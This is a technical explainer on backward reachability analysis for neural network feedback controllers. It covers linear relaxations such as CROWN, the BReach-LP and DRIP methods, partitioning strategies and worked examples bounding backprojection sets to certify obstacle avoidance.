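# Combining forward and backward analysis to bound the backprojection sets of neural network controllers

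## Backprojection sets and the safety guarantee they give

A neural network controller takes in the state of a physical system, such as the position and speed of a robot, and returns the next command for the system to carry out. Engineers use these controllers for walking over rough ground, recovering a drone from an aggressive manoeuvre and handling objects, all of which are hard for classical control methods. Standard training does not guarantee how the network will behave on states outside its training data. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists poor performance in unfamiliar settings and vulnerability to adversarial inputs among the reasons for verifying learned robot policies. Simulation alone cannot provide this guarantee, because any finite number of runs leaves most starting states untested.

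Reachability analysis works with sets of states instead of single runs. A forward analysis computes where the system can go from all its possible starting states. A backward analysis starts from the states the system must avoid, usually a region around an obstacle, and computes which earlier states lead there. The system is safe if it begins in none of those earlier states. For classical systems, the two analyses differ only by a change of variables. A neural network in the loop makes backward analysis much harder, and most research has focused on forward analysis. *BernBRS* (November 2026), which presents a backward method for networks with polynomial activation functions, still called the problem "notoriously difficult".

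### A robot and an obstacle

Rober, Everett and How (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, studied a simplified ground robot that has to get past a square obstacle spanning −1 to 1 in both coordinates. The robot's state is its position in the plane, and its control input is its velocity. They wrote a rule that steers the robot above the obstacle when it is above the horizontal axis and below the obstacle when it is below the axis. They then trained a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons each to reproduce the rule, using 100,000 positions sampled between −10 and 10 in each coordinate.

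Once a second the network reads the position and returns a velocity, the robot moves, and the cycle repeats. In general form:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B π(x(t)) + c

Here x(t) is the state at step t and π is the network. The matrices A and B describe how the current state and the control input affect the next state, and c is a known constant. For the robot, A and B are identity matrices and c is zero, so the next position is the current position plus one second's travel. A system whose control input comes from a neural network at every time step is called a neural feedback loop. Below, f(x) = A x + B π(x) + c is the state one step after x.

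### Four sets of states

The target set T contains the states that the system must avoid. Linear inequalities usually describe it:

T = {x : H x ≤ h}

Each row of H, with the matching entry of h, gives one face of the region. The robot's square needs four rows.

The backprojection set contains the states from which the given controller takes the system into T. For one step and for t steps:

P(1) = {x : A x + B π(x) + c ∈ T}

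P(t) = {x : applying f to x t times gives a state in T}

The backreachable set ignores the controller and keeps only the limits on what it may command. Writing U for the set of permitted control inputs:

R(1) = {x : A x + B v + c ∈ T for some v in U}

Likewise, R(t) contains the states from which some controller with outputs in U would take the system into T in t steps.

Every backprojection set lies inside the backreachable set for the same number of steps. If a state x is in P(1), the network's output π(x) is a permitted input that moves the system into T. R(1) contains every state for which such an input exists, so x is also in R(1). The same argument works for t steps, with π as the "some controller" in the definition. This assumes that the network's outputs always lie in U.

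The two sets can differ greatly in size. Suppose the robot can move at most one unit per second in each coordinate. Then R(1) is the square from −2 to 2, four times the area of the obstacle, because from any point in that square some permitted velocity takes the robot into the obstacle within a second. If the controller always avoids the obstacle, P(1) is empty. Rober and colleagues point out that in this ideal case a backward computation could stop early, whereas a forward one has to run through every time step.

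The forward reachable set at time t contains every state the system can be in after t steps if it starts in a given initial set, X₀. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) defines it recursively, starting with X₀ and applying f to the whole set at each step.

The names vary between papers. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) use "backward reachable set" for the backprojection set defined above, the states from which the actual controller leads to the target. They do not need to distinguish the two terms because their method requires no separate set based on control limits.

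### The avoidance certificate

Computing P(t) exactly is intractable for most networks, so the methods compute an over-approximation, P̄(t), which contains all of P(t) and possibly other states. This is enough to prove safety over a horizon of N steps. If X₀ shares no state with T or with any of P̄(1), …, P̄(N), then no run that starts in X₀ is in T at any step up to N. A run that entered T at step t would, by definition, have started in P(t) and therefore in P̄(t), which contains no state of X₀.

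An under-approximation cannot give this guarantee, because it may leave out states that lead to the target, and the system may start in one of them. It is suited to targets that are goals rather than obstacles, since the system is certain to reach the target from every state inside it.

The certificate can prove safety but not collision, because an overlap between X₀ and some P̄(t) may mean a real collision or may come from slack in the approximation. A looser bound therefore makes the certificate harder to obtain, but never makes it wrong. However tight the bound is, the guarantee covers only the moments at which the model updates, not the motion in between, so a designer may want a target somewhat larger than the obstacle. The guarantee also holds for the model f, which a real robot follows only approximately.

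Rober, Everett and How tried the certificate on a case where a standard forward analysis fails. They centred the robot's initial set on the horizontal axis, so that some starting points lead above the obstacle and others below it. A forward method that encloses all possible positions at each step in a single box has to cover both groups of paths and the space between them, including the obstacle. It therefore cannot certify safety, even though no collision can happen. Splitting the initial set in two would help only if the split ran exactly along the line where the controller switches from one route to the other, which may be difficult to find. The backward analysis covered the same nine steps, and none of its sets touched the initial set. It took 2.35 seconds, compared with 0.5 seconds for the forward analysis.

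They also checked that the method does not approve a bad controller. They retrained the network with a deliberate fault that sent the robot towards the obstacle from positions along one diagonal. The robot then reached the obstacle in six seconds. The over-approximations for five and six steps overlapped the initial set, so the method did not certify the controller as safe.

### Why the network cannot simply run backwards

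*Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why P(1) cannot be found by undoing the network's operations one at a time, from the control input back to the state.

The first difficulty in working backwards is the activation function. A ReLU, the most common choice, returns max(0, z) for an input z. An output of 3 can come only from an input of 3, but an output of 0 can come from any input that is zero or negative. If several neurons in a layer return zero, the set of possible inputs to that layer is unbounded in several directions.

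The other difficulty is that the weight matrices generally have no inverse. The last matrix in the robot's network maps ten hidden values to two velocity components, so each velocity it can produce corresponds to a set of hidden values with at least eight dimensions. The first matrix maps two position coordinates to ten values, so most combinations of ten values do not come from any position. The ten-by-ten matrix between them may also be singular. Some researchers have designed invertible networks, or training procedures that favour invertibility, but an analysis that relied on them would apply to far fewer controllers.

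The backprojection set of a ReLU network can be computed exactly. For a fixed pattern of active neurons (which return their input) and inactive neurons (which return zero), the network is a linear function, and the states that lead into T form a polytope. The backprojection set is the union of these polytopes over all patterns. The robot's twenty neurons allow 2²⁰ patterns, about a million. A two-dimensional state can produce only a small share of them, but the number grows quickly with larger networks and more state variables. Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023) note in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* that optimising exactly over the set of inputs that lead to a given output is NP-complete, so nobody expects an algorithm that stays fast on every large network. Practical methods replace the network with simpler functions that bound it from above and below.

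### Linear relaxation of a single neuron

Take one ReLU and suppose that its input z lies somewhere between l and u, with l below zero and u above it. Over this interval the graph of the neuron runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then climbs to (u, u). The smallest convex region that contains this bent line is the triangle with those three corners. Its lower edges are the lines 0 and z, and its upper edge is the line

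u(z − l)/(u − l)

The triangle's base has length |l| and its height is u, so its area is |l|u/2. This area measures how much information the relaxation loses, since the true neuron occupies only the two lower edges. Doubling the interval from [−1, 1] to [−2, 2] quadruples the area from 0.5 to 2.

A neuron whose interval contains both negative and positive values is unstable. If l is zero or more, the ReLU returns z unchanged, and if u is zero or less, it returns 0. In both cases the neuron is stable, and the relaxation is exact because the ReLU's graph over the interval is a single straight line. LeCates and Wu (2026) explain in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* that narrower intervals shrink the triangles of unstable neurons and make some neurons stable, so those neurons add no error.

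The triangle is the tightest convex description of a single neuron. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) revisits an earlier finding that relaxing each neuron separately limits how tight the final bounds can be, even when the relaxed problem is solved exactly. With this kind of relaxation, the main way left to improve the bounds is to use better intervals.

### From one neuron to a whole network

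*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN for testing image classifiers. CROWN extends such lines to a whole network and simplifies the triangle a little further. It replaces the two lower edges with one line through the origin, with a slope between 0 and 1, so that every neuron has one linear function above it and one below. The gap beneath the ReLU has area u²/2 if the slope is 0 and l²/2 if it is 1, and CROWN picks the slope with the smaller gap.

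The procedure then moves from the output of the network to its input. Each component of the control input is a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. To bound that sum from above, CROWN replaces every neuron that has a positive weight with its upper line and every neuron that has a negative weight with its lower line. This gives a linear function of the inputs to that layer. Multiplying by the preceding weight matrix turns it into a linear function of the previous layer's neurons, with no further approximation. CROWN repeats these steps until the bound depends only on the state x, and obtains a lower bound in the same way with the upper and lower lines swapped. The result is a linear relaxation of the controller, which consists of two linear functions of the state that bound the network's output from above and below. CROWN works backward through the layers within a single time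 step, which is unrelated to going backward in time.

Each neuron's lines depend on its intermediate bounds, l and u. CROWN computes these by applying the same procedure to the part of the network that ends at that neuron, starting with the first layer. For m layers of n neurons each, the computation grows in proportion to m²n³. Zhang and colleagues bounded a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the lower slopes by gradient descent instead of fixing them by rule. According to LeCates and Wu, α-CROWN underlies the two best tools in the two editions of VNN-COMP, a competition for network verifiers, that preceded their paper.

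### The relaxation needs the states that the analysis is looking for

The two linear functions are valid only for the range of states that went into the intermediate bounds. This range is the relaxation domain, and the quality of the result depends heavily on it. Consider a controller with one state variable and two neurons:

π(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1)

Its output is 0 up to x = −1, rises steadily to 2 at x = 1, and stays there. Over the domain from −2 to 2, the input of the first neuron ranges from −1 to 3 and that of the second from −3 to 1. Both are unstable, and CROWN gives

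0.75x + 0.5 ≤ π(x) ≤ 0.75x + 1.5

This is a band of width 1 around a function whose values span only 2. For the same network over the domain from −1 to 1, one neuron's input ranges from 0 to 2 and the other's from −2 to 0. Both neurons are now stable, so CROWN returns π(x) = x + 1 with no error.

In a forward analysis the domain is the set of states that the system may occupy now, which is known, but in a backward analysis the natural domain is the backprojection set, which is unknown. Guessing a small region is unsafe because the linear functions are valid only inside the domain, so a state outside it could lead straight into the obstacle without appearing in the result. The domain therefore has to contain every backprojection state that matters for the certificate, even though it must be chosen before those states are known.

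A method has to assume a domain of states before it can relax the network. The whole operating region, meaning all physically possible states, is a safe choice, but Kotha and colleagues describe the resulting bounds as "almost vacuous". Rober, Everett and How begin with a box around the backreachable set, which they can find from the control limits by linear programming without analyzing the network. Other methods take the domain from forward reachable sets. In *DRIP*, Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei (2022) use the result of each round as the domain for the next. They trace the looseness of earlier bounds to the assumed domain, because a cautious assumption produces a backprojection set much larger than the true one.

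## How a wide range of states loosens the bound

In 2021 Everett, Habibi and colleagues proposed relaxing the network over the backreachable set to find states that are certain to reach a goal. Rober, Everett and How adapted the idea to obstacles in a method called BReach-LP. It gives a valid bound for any controller that CROWN can relax, but the bound can be many times larger than the true set, mainly because the backreachable set is so wide.

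### Two rounds of linear programs

A linear program finds the largest or smallest value of a linear function under linear constraints, and solvers do this quickly and exactly. BReach-LP first ignores the network. For each state variable, it finds the smallest and largest value that satisfies

A x + B v + c ∈ T,  v ∈ U

Two programs per variable give a box, R̄(1), that contains the backreachable set. CROWN then relaxes the controller over this box and returns two linear functions, π_L and π_U, with π_L(x) ≤ π(x) ≤ π_U(x) for every x in the box. The second round repeats the minimisation and maximisation under tighter constraints:

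A x + B v + c ∈ T,  π_L(x) ≤ v ≤ π_U(x),  x ∈ R̄(1)

The answers form the box P̄(1). This box over-approximates the backprojection set P(1) because every state x in P(1) lies in R̄(1), where the linear functions are valid, so the controller's output v = π(x) satisfies every constraint.

The first round allows any input the actuators can produce, while the second allows only inputs between π_L(x) and π_U(x). If those functions are far apart, the second round removes few states. The gap between them depends on the size of R̄(1), which depends on the actuators, the plant and the target, but not on the controller.

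Rober, Katz and colleagues also restrict x to the system's operating region in both rounds. The target alone does not rule out unrealistic earlier states. A vehicle at an extreme speed could reach the obstacle from very far away, so without a limit on speed the box would have to include those distant positions.

### A one-dimensional example

Consider a system with a single state variable and a controller with a single neuron:

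x' = x + u,  u = −0.5·ReLU(x)

The controller leaves negative states unchanged and halves positive ones. The actuator accepts inputs from −3 to 3, and the target is the interval [−0.5, 0.5].

The true backprojection set is [−0.5, 1]. A negative state stays in place, so it ends in the target if it is at least −0.5. A positive state x moves to 0.5x, so it ends in the target if it is at most 1.

The first round of programs asks which states some input between −3 and 3 could bring into the target. The answer is [−3.5, 3.5], a range almost five times as long as the true set. Over this range the neuron is unstable, and the triangle from the previous section gives

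max(0, x) ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ 0.5x + 1.75

Multiplying by −0.5 and adding x bounds the next state:

0.75x − 0.875 ≤ x' ≤ min(x, 0.5x)

The second round keeps every x for which this interval overlaps the target. They overlap when the lower bound is at most 0.5, which gives x ≤ 1.833, and the upper bound is at least −0.5, which gives x ≥ −0.5. The resulting set is [−0.5, 1.833], about 1.56 times the length of the true set. States between 1 and 1.833 do not reach the target, but the relaxation is too loose to exclude them.

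This calculation uses both lower faces of the triangle. CROWN uses a single lower line, and for this range its rule for choosing the slope ties between 0 and 1. A slope of 0 gives the same bound, while a slope of 1 moves its left end from −0.5 to −1.

Suppose an engineer fits a stronger actuator without changing the controller. The true backprojection set stays the same, because the controller never commands more than 0.5 in magnitude anywhere in that set. But the bound grows, because its right end is (m + 2.5)/3 when the actuator accepts inputs from −m to m.

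| Control limit m | Backreachable set | First bound | Length relative to the true set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | [−1, 1] | [−0.5, 1] | 1 |
| 3 | [−3.5, 3.5] | [−0.5, 1.833] | 1.56 |
| 6 | [−6.5, 6.5] | [−0.5, 2.833] | 2.22 |
| 12 | [−12.5, 12.5] | [−0.5, 4.833] | 3.56 |

Methods that represent sets as hybrid zonotopes instead of boxes have the same difficulty. According to *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), they often use the whole domain as the assumed range for a backward analysis.

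### How the error grows over several steps

To go back a second step, BReach-LP treats P̄(1) as the new target and repeats both rounds. P̄(2) then contains every state that leads into P̄(1), including those that lead only to its superfluous part.

In the example, the new target is [−0.5, 1.833] and the new backreachable set is [−3.5, 4.833]. Relaxing the neuron over this wider range gives a two-step bound of [−0.5, 4.01], whereas the true two-step set is [−0.5, 2]. The bound is longer than the true set by 0.83 after one step and by 2.01 after two.

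With more than one state variable, the boxes themselves add error. Rober, Everett and How tested their method on a double integrator, a point mass whose control input is its acceleration. With position p, velocity s and a time step of one second, it moves according to

p' = p + s + 0.5u,  s' = s + u

Suppose the acceleration is zero and the target is a square with sides of length 1. The states that lead into it form a parallelogram with the same area, slanted because a faster mass has to start further back. The smallest upright box around this parallelogram has twice its area. Half of the box is therefore states that miss the target, and the next step back treats them as part of the target. Numerical analysts call this the wrapping effect.

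An analysis that boxes the set after every step, as BReach-LP does, is called concrete. The alternative is a symbolic analysis, which keeps the constraints of several steps in one problem. Rober, Everett and How use it in a second method, ReBReach-LP, which starts from the boxes that BReach-LP has found and tightens them. For two steps, with y as the intermediate state and w as the second input, it looks for the smallest and largest values of each variable of x under

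y = A x + B v + c,  y ∈ P̄(1),  A y + B w + c ∈ T

Linear functions also bound v at x and w at y. These constraints require the system to continue from P̄(1) into the original target, so they exclude states that can reach only the superfluous part of the box. For the first move, ReBReach-LP also relaxes the network over P̄(2), which is smaller than the backreachable set.

Both changes help in the one-dimensional example. Relaxing the second move over P̄(1) limits the intermediate state to 1.15, compared with 1.83 using the box alone. Relaxing the first move over [−0.5, 4.01] instead of [−3.5, 4.833] tightens the bound further, and the final result is [−0.5, 2.47].

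On the double integrator, with a controller of two layers of five neurons, ReBReach-LP reduced the error at the last step from 21.96 to 2.74, the 88% reduction in conservatism that Rober, Everett and How report. They define the error as the excess area of the bound divided by the area of the tightest box around the true set, which they estimated by simulation. The bound therefore shrank from almost 23 times the area of that box to 3.74 times. The computation took 3.38 seconds instead of 1.35.

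Rober, Katz and colleagues combined the two methods into HyBReach-LP, which avoids the second pass by imposing the constraints of all later steps the first time it computes each set. HyBReach-LP still has to relax the network at the current step over the backreachable set, because no smaller box is available yet. They repeated the double-integrator experiment with all three methods, using faster code that reuses the structure of each linear program and skips programs that cannot change the result. The table shows the three methods' errors and running times next to the two-step bounds for the one-dimensional example.

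| Method | Two-step bound in the example (true set [−0.5, 2]) | Error on the double integrator | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BReach-LP | [−0.5, 4.01] | 24.5 | 0.86 |
| HyBReach-LP | [−0.5, 3.05] | 4.68 | 0.84 |
| ReBReach-LP | [−0.5, 2.47] | 2.97 | 1.43 |

HyBReach-LP removed about four fifths of BReach-LP's error without extra computation, and Rober, Katz and colleagues made it their standard method for linear systems.

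### Splitting the backreachable set

The older remedy for a wide range of states is partitioning, which divides the backreachable set into cells, relaxes the network over each cell separately and joins the results. Everett, Habibi and colleagues used it in 2021, and without it their under-approximation was sometimes empty.

Suppose the range [−3.5, 3.5] from the example is cut into three equal cells. In the left cell, the neuron is inactive and every state stays below −1.16, so none reaches the target. In the right cell, the neuron is active and the next state is always at least 0.58, so again none reaches the target. Only the middle cell, from about −1.17 to 1.17, needs a relaxation, and the relaxation gives [−0.5, 1.06]. The three cells remove more than nine tenths of the excess length. Two equal cells would remove all of it, because the cut at zero falls exactly where the neuron becomes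 active. A larger network has many such boundaries, running in different directions through the state space, and a grid will rarely line up with them.

Every cell needs its own relaxation and linear programs. Cutting each of n state variables into k parts produces kⁿ cells, so a uniform grid soon requires a lot of computation. For a quadrotor with six state variables, the coarsest uniform grid that proved safety had 15,625 cells.

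Rober, Katz and colleagues therefore developed a guided method, which makes its cuts where they are most likely to shrink the bound:

1. It draws random states from the backreachable set, simulates them and puts a box around those that reach the target. Any valid bounding box has to contain this sample box, so cutting inside it would be a waste of time.
2. It takes the cell that extends furthest from the sample box and cuts it in two. If the cell contains successful samples, the cut keeps them all on one side. Otherwise it goes through the middle.
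3. It sets aside any new cell in which the constraints have no solution, or which is already very small, and returns to the second step until it has used up its budget of cells.

The samples affect only where the method splits cells. The bound comes from relaxations that hold over entire cells, so a poor sample can waste computation but cannot make the result unsafe. On the double integrator, guided splitting took about 2 seconds to reach the lowest error the method could achieve. A uniform grid of 12 × 12 cells took 5 seconds and did not reach that error.

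### Why finer cells stop helping

Rober, Katz and colleagues measured that lowest error, which was still above zero, with a uniform grid of 100 × 100 cells. Further splitting made no difference. They attributed the remaining error to the upright boxes, which fit the slanted backprojection sets badly, and suggested trying other shapes.

Rober, Everett and colleagues (2022) tested this suggestion in *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops* by replacing the upright boxes with rectangles that could rotate to fit the set and splitting the backreachable set into up to 100 guided cells. The error still levelled off above zero, so a somewhat better shape was not enough to eliminate it.

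The looseness comes from the later moves. When the analysis computes P̄(2), each cell has its own tight relaxation for the first move. The second move can start anywhere in P̄(1), and the linear program uses a single pair of linear functions for it, which must be valid across all of P̄(1). The tight relaxations from the previous step's cells no longer apply, and splitting the range more finely at step two does not tighten the functions for the second move.

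P̄(1) can contain a corner state from which the controller actually misses the target, because the loose functions allow an input that would take the system there. All states that lead to that corner then end up in P̄(2), and splitting at step two cannot remove them.

The error floor occurs only when both the shape and the relaxation are imperfect. P̄(1) would have no such corners if it matched the true set exactly, and the constraints would exclude the corners if the relaxation over P̄(1) were exact. The one-dimensional example has no floor because an interval can match the true set [−0.5, 1] exactly, and it does once the cells are well placed.

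In principle, an analysis could keep the tight relaxations by solving a separate program for every sequence of cells the system might pass through. With 144 cells at each of five steps, that would be about 62 billion programs.

### Splitting the target as well

Rober, Everett and colleagues get below the floor by also splitting the target into pieces and tracing each piece back separately through all the time steps. Each piece has a smaller backprojection set than the whole target, which shrinks the boxes at every step and the ranges over which later moves need a relaxation. The union of the results covers the original backprojection set, because a state that reaches the target must reach one of its pieces.

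Splitting only the target barely tightens the bound. In the one-dimensional example, halving the target gives the pieces [−0.5, 0] and [0, 0.5], whose backreachable sets are [−3.5, 3] and [−3, 3.5]. Each set is 6.5 long, compared with 7 for the whole target, because the control limits account for 6 units of the length however small the piece is. The combined bound is [−0.5, 1.79], compared with [−0.5, 1.833] without splitting.

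To tighten the bound, the HyBReach-LP+ algorithm splits the target once at the start, then splits the backreachable set of each piece into cells at every time step. The cells tighten the relaxation for the current step, and the smaller target pieces keep the relaxations for later steps tight. "Hybrid" in the paper's title refers to these two kinds of splitting, not to a combination of forward and backward analysis, and the algorithm uses no forward reachable sets.

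One comparison of the strategies used the double integrator over five steps and averaged the error over five randomly placed targets. Splitting only the target did worst, and splitting only the backreachable set did better until its error stopped falling. Splitting both reduced the error by nearly a factor of ten for the same computation time.

Two of their settings show that the error depends heavily on which set is divided. With the target whole and the backreachable set divided into 144 cells, the error had reached its floor. With a 4 × 4 grid on the target and 9 cells for each piece, which also makes 144 combinations, the error came close to zero. A 2 × 2 grid on the target had its own, lower floor, and finer target grids continued to reduce the error with no apparent limit. This is clear evidence that the explanation of the floor is right, but it is weak evidence about larger problems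 because the system had only two state variables and the controller had ten hidden neurons.

### Splitting in many dimensions

The paper on *BernBRS* tests the method of Rober and colleagues, with splitting of the input range, on a much harder problem. It adapts the method to networks with polynomial activation functions and applies it to image classifiers with up to 2.3 million parameters. Each run started from a small box around an image, and about half of the box belonged to the true set. In 105 of 108 runs, the method returned the whole box, after a median of 4,095 splits.

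The splits make 4,096 cells, the same number that twelve rounds of halving would produce. The smallest images in the test have 784 pixels, so most pixels' ranges remain uncut in any given cell.

*BernBRS* itself used about 400 splits per run and chose them differently. It calculates each neuron's contribution to the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the output. Halving the interval of a neuron's input reduces the width of that neuron's relaxation to about a quarter, so the method can estimate the benefit of each split in advance. When there are many inputs, splitting a neuron's interval usually helps more than splitting the range of any single input. With these splits, the true set filled between about 51% and 90% of the bound, compared with about 50% for the older method, and the gains were smallest on some of the widest networks. Image classifiers have far more inputs than most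 controllers have state variables, so the test exaggerates the difficulty for control, but in both cases the number of cells needed to narrow every variable grows exponentially with the number of variables.

Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei argue that partitioning methods are "fundamentally hindered" by starting from the backreachable set. Much of the computation goes to ruling out states that the controller would never bring near the target, as in the outer two of the three cells above. Their method, DRIP, shrinks the range of states first, and an analysis can still partition the smaller range.

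## Refining the range of states in a loop

DRIP (Domain Refinement Iteration with Polytopes) starts from the same box around the backreachable set as BReach-LP, but relaxes the network over that box only once. This first pass produces an over-approximation of the backprojection set that is usually smaller than the box. DRIP then relaxes the network again over this set, obtains tighter linear functions, removes more states and repeats. Everett and colleagues combine the loop with two changes that let the analysis use polytopes instead of boxes.

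### From the faces of the target to bounds on earlier states

DRIP obtains its bound without BReach-LP's second round of linear programs. Recall that the target is T = {x : H x ≤ h}, with one row of H for each face. Take a single row, Hᵢ, and apply it to the next state:

Hᵢ f(x) = Hᵢ A x + Hᵢ B π(x) + Hᵢ c

Only the middle term is nonlinear, and it is a weighted sum of the network's outputs. CROWN can bound such a sum from below by a linear function of the state. Adding the other two terms gives a row Mᵢ and a number nᵢ with

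Mᵢ x + nᵢ ≤ Hᵢ f(x)  for every x in the relaxation domain

If x leads into the target, then Hᵢ f(x) ≤ hᵢ as well. The two inequalities together give

Mᵢ x ≤ hᵢ − nᵢ

Each face of the target therefore gives one half-space of earlier states. The intersection of these half-spaces is the polytope {x : M x ≤ h − n}, which contains every state in the domain that leads into T.

In the one-dimensional example, x' = x − 0.5·ReLU(x), and the target [−0.5, 0.5] has two faces, x' ≤ 0.5 and −x' ≤ 0.5. Over the range [−3.5, 3.5], the face x' ≤ 0.5 gives M = 0.75 and n = −0.875, so x ≤ 1.833. The face −x' ≤ 0.5 gives x ≥ −0.5 if CROWN uses the lower line with slope 0. The linear programs found the same bounds.

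The advantage appears with two or more state variables. For the double integrator with zero acceleration, BReach-LP has to enclose the slanted parallelogram of states in an axis-aligned box. Using the target's faces as objectives instead gives M = H A, and the polytope is the parallelogram itself. The target and the dynamics determine the directions of its sides, so they don't have to be chosen in advance.

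Bounding the weighted sum directly can also give tighter bounds than bounding each control input separately. Suppose a controller's two outputs are ReLU(z) and −ReLU(z), and one face of the target limits their sum. Separate bounds allow a range of values for the sum, although it is always zero. CROWN adds the neuron's two weights before bounding the ReLU with a line, so they cancel and the neuron drops out of the calculation.

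However, DRIP loses some precision because it checks each face of the target separately, whereas BReach-LP's linear programs require one control input to satisfy all the faces at once. DRIP can therefore keep a state when one input within the bounds satisfies one face and a different input satisfies another.

### The loop

For a single time step, DRIP works as follows:

1. Solve two linear programs per state variable to find the box around the backreachable set. Call this box D₀.
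2. Relax the closed loop over the current set Dₖ, using the rows of H as objectives, to obtain M and n.
3. Cut the current set with the new half-spaces: Dₖ₊₁ = {x ∈ Dₖ : M x ≤ h − n}.
4. Return to step 2 with Dₖ₊₁ as the domain, until the passes run out or the volume has almost stopped shrinking.

In the one-dimensional example, the lower end reaches its true value of −0.5 in the first pass, and the later passes tighten the upper end:

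| Pass | Relaxation domain | Result | Length relative to the true set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−3.5, 3.5] | [−0.5, 1.833] | 1.556 |
| 2 | [−0.5, 1.833] | [−0.5, 1.147] | 1.098 |
| 3 | [−0.5, 1.147] | [−0.5, 1.034] | 1.023 |
| 4 | [−0.5, 1.034] | [−0.5, 1.008] | 1.006 |

The improvement comes entirely from the neuron's upper line. Over [−3.5, 3.5] that line is 0.5x + 1.75, which at x = 1.5 allows a ReLU output of up to 2.5, although the true output is 1.5. Over [−0.5, 1.833] the line rises from 0 at x = −0.5 to 1.833 at x = 1.833, and at x = 1.5 it allows at most 1.57. The state 1.5 actually moves to 0.75, outside the target. With the looser line, the lower bound on its next state is 0.25, which is inside the target. The tighter line raises that bound to 0.71, so the second pass removes the state.

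The loop also removes most of the dependence on the actuator. With a control limit of 12 instead of 3, the first pass gives an upper end of 4.833, but the next three give 1.329, 1.071 and 1.017. In general, a pass that starts with the range [−0.5, r] returns the upper end

(3r + 1)/(2r + 2)

This value is below 1.5 however large r is, so a stronger actuator makes the first result much worse but all later ones only slightly worse.

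Akinwande and colleagues extended the loop to nonlinear plants. They stop it when a pass shrinks the volume by less than about 1%, or after ten passes. This rule would end the one-dimensional example after the fifth pass, with the upper end at 1.002.

### Why the loop never loses a dangerous state

The loop uses its own estimate of the backprojection set to decide where the relaxation has to be valid. This is safe because, by induction, every Dₖ contains all of P(1), the true one-step backprojection set within the operating region.

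D₀ contains P(1) because it contains the backreachable set, and the controller's outputs are permitted inputs.

Suppose that Dₖ contains P(1), and take any state x in P(1). Since x lies in Dₖ, the linear bound computed over Dₖ is valid at x, so M x + n ≤ H f(x). Since x leads into the target, H f(x) ≤ h. Therefore M x ≤ h − n, so the cut does not remove x, and x lies in Dₖ₊₁. This holds for every x in P(1), so Dₖ₊₁ contains P(1), which completes the induction.

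The result is correct, but the last step of the published proof is worded the wrong way round. It suggests that, because of the relaxation gap, P(1) may include states that violate the bound. No such state can exist, since every true predecessor lies in the old domain, where the bound holds.

The proof implies that an analyst can stop after any pass and still have a valid bound, so the number of passes affects only tightness. But the starting set D₀ must contain every dangerous state. If D₀ came from simulated samples and missed one, the relaxation might be invalid there, and no later pass could restore the state because each set is a subset of the one before.

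Step 3 keeps the old half-spaces so that the sets never grow from one pass to the next. This is necessary because a new relaxation can be tighter in one direction and looser in another. In the second pass of the example, the domain is [−0.5, 1.833], and CROWN's rule picks a lower line with slope 1 because the positive part of the range is longer. This line gives only x ≥ −1, but the lower bound stays at −0.5 because the bound from the first pass still applies.

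A cut sometimes leaves Dₖ empty. Every Dₖ contains P(1), so P(1) must then be empty too. This means no state in the operating region leads into the target in one step. A run that enters the target later must pass through such a state just before entering, so an empty P(1) also rules out every later entry from any starting point outside the target, as long as the system stays in the operating region. If the set first becomes empty at step t of a longer analysis, no run can be in the target after t or more steps, and the analysis can stop there.

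### When the loop reaches the true set, and when it stalls

The sets D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on always converge to a limit, because each lies inside the previous one. This does not guarantee that the limit is the true set, and Everett and colleagues left the convergence of DRIP to future work.

In the one-dimensional example it can be answered directly. Subtracting the true value 1 from the formula for the upper end shows that a pass changes the excess from r − 1 to

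(r − 1)/(2(r + 1))

Since r is at least 1, each pass leaves at most a quarter of the excess. The upper end tends to 1 but never reaches it.

The triangle around a ReLU has no gap at either end of its interval. At the upper end r, the upper line meets the true function, so the relaxation gives the exact next state of r. If that next state lies outside the target, the next pass removes r and some of the states next to it. The loop can settle only when both ends of the range actually lead into the target. The same argument covers any controller with one state variable and one hidden layer, if the relaxation keeps all three sides of each triangle. The loop then converges to the smallest interval around the true set.

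The proviso is needed because CROWN keeps only one of the two lower sides. If CROWN breaks the tie in the first pass of the example with slope 1, the first result is [−1, 1.833]. This range's positive part is longer than its negative part, so CROWN uses slope 1 again in every later pass, and the lower end never moves. The next results are [−1, 1.217], [−1, 1.068] and [−1, 1.022], and they tend to [−1, 1], which is a third longer than the true set. More passes will never remove the states between −1 and −0.5, which do not reach the target, but adding the half-space for slope 0 would remove them at once.

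With two state variables, the loop can stall even with the full triangle. Consider a system whose variables x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1. At each step, the control input becomes the new x₁ and the old x₁ becomes the new x₂. The actuator accepts inputs from 0 to 1, and the controller returns half the distance between the two variables:

π(x) = 0.5·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5·ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Let the target contain the states in which x₁ is at least 0.9. The controller brings the system to the target only from states in which x₁ and x₂ differ by at least 1.8. These states form two triangles at opposite corners of the square of possible states and together cover 1% of its area.

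The backreachable set is the whole square, where the input z of each neuron ranges from −2 to 2, so the upper line is 0.5z + 1. The two neurons' inputs are equal and opposite, so the sloping parts of the two lines cancel, leaving π(x) ≤ 1 at every state. The target requires a control input of only 0.9, so the pass removes nothing. The next pass starts from the same square, so repeating the loop leaves the set a hundred times too large. The restriction to convex sets explains only part of this excess, since the smallest convex set around the two triangles covers 19% of the square.

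The argument from the one-dimensional case fails at the corner (1, 1). Both neurons have an input of 0 there, which is in the middle of their intervals, where the gap between the upper line and the ReLU is widest. With one state variable and one hidden layer, the ends of the domain are also the ends of every neuron's interval, but with more variables, many neurons may have inputs inside their intervals at a corner of the domain. A second hidden layer can cause the same problem even with one state variable, because its neurons may receive their largest and smallest inputs in the middle of the domain.

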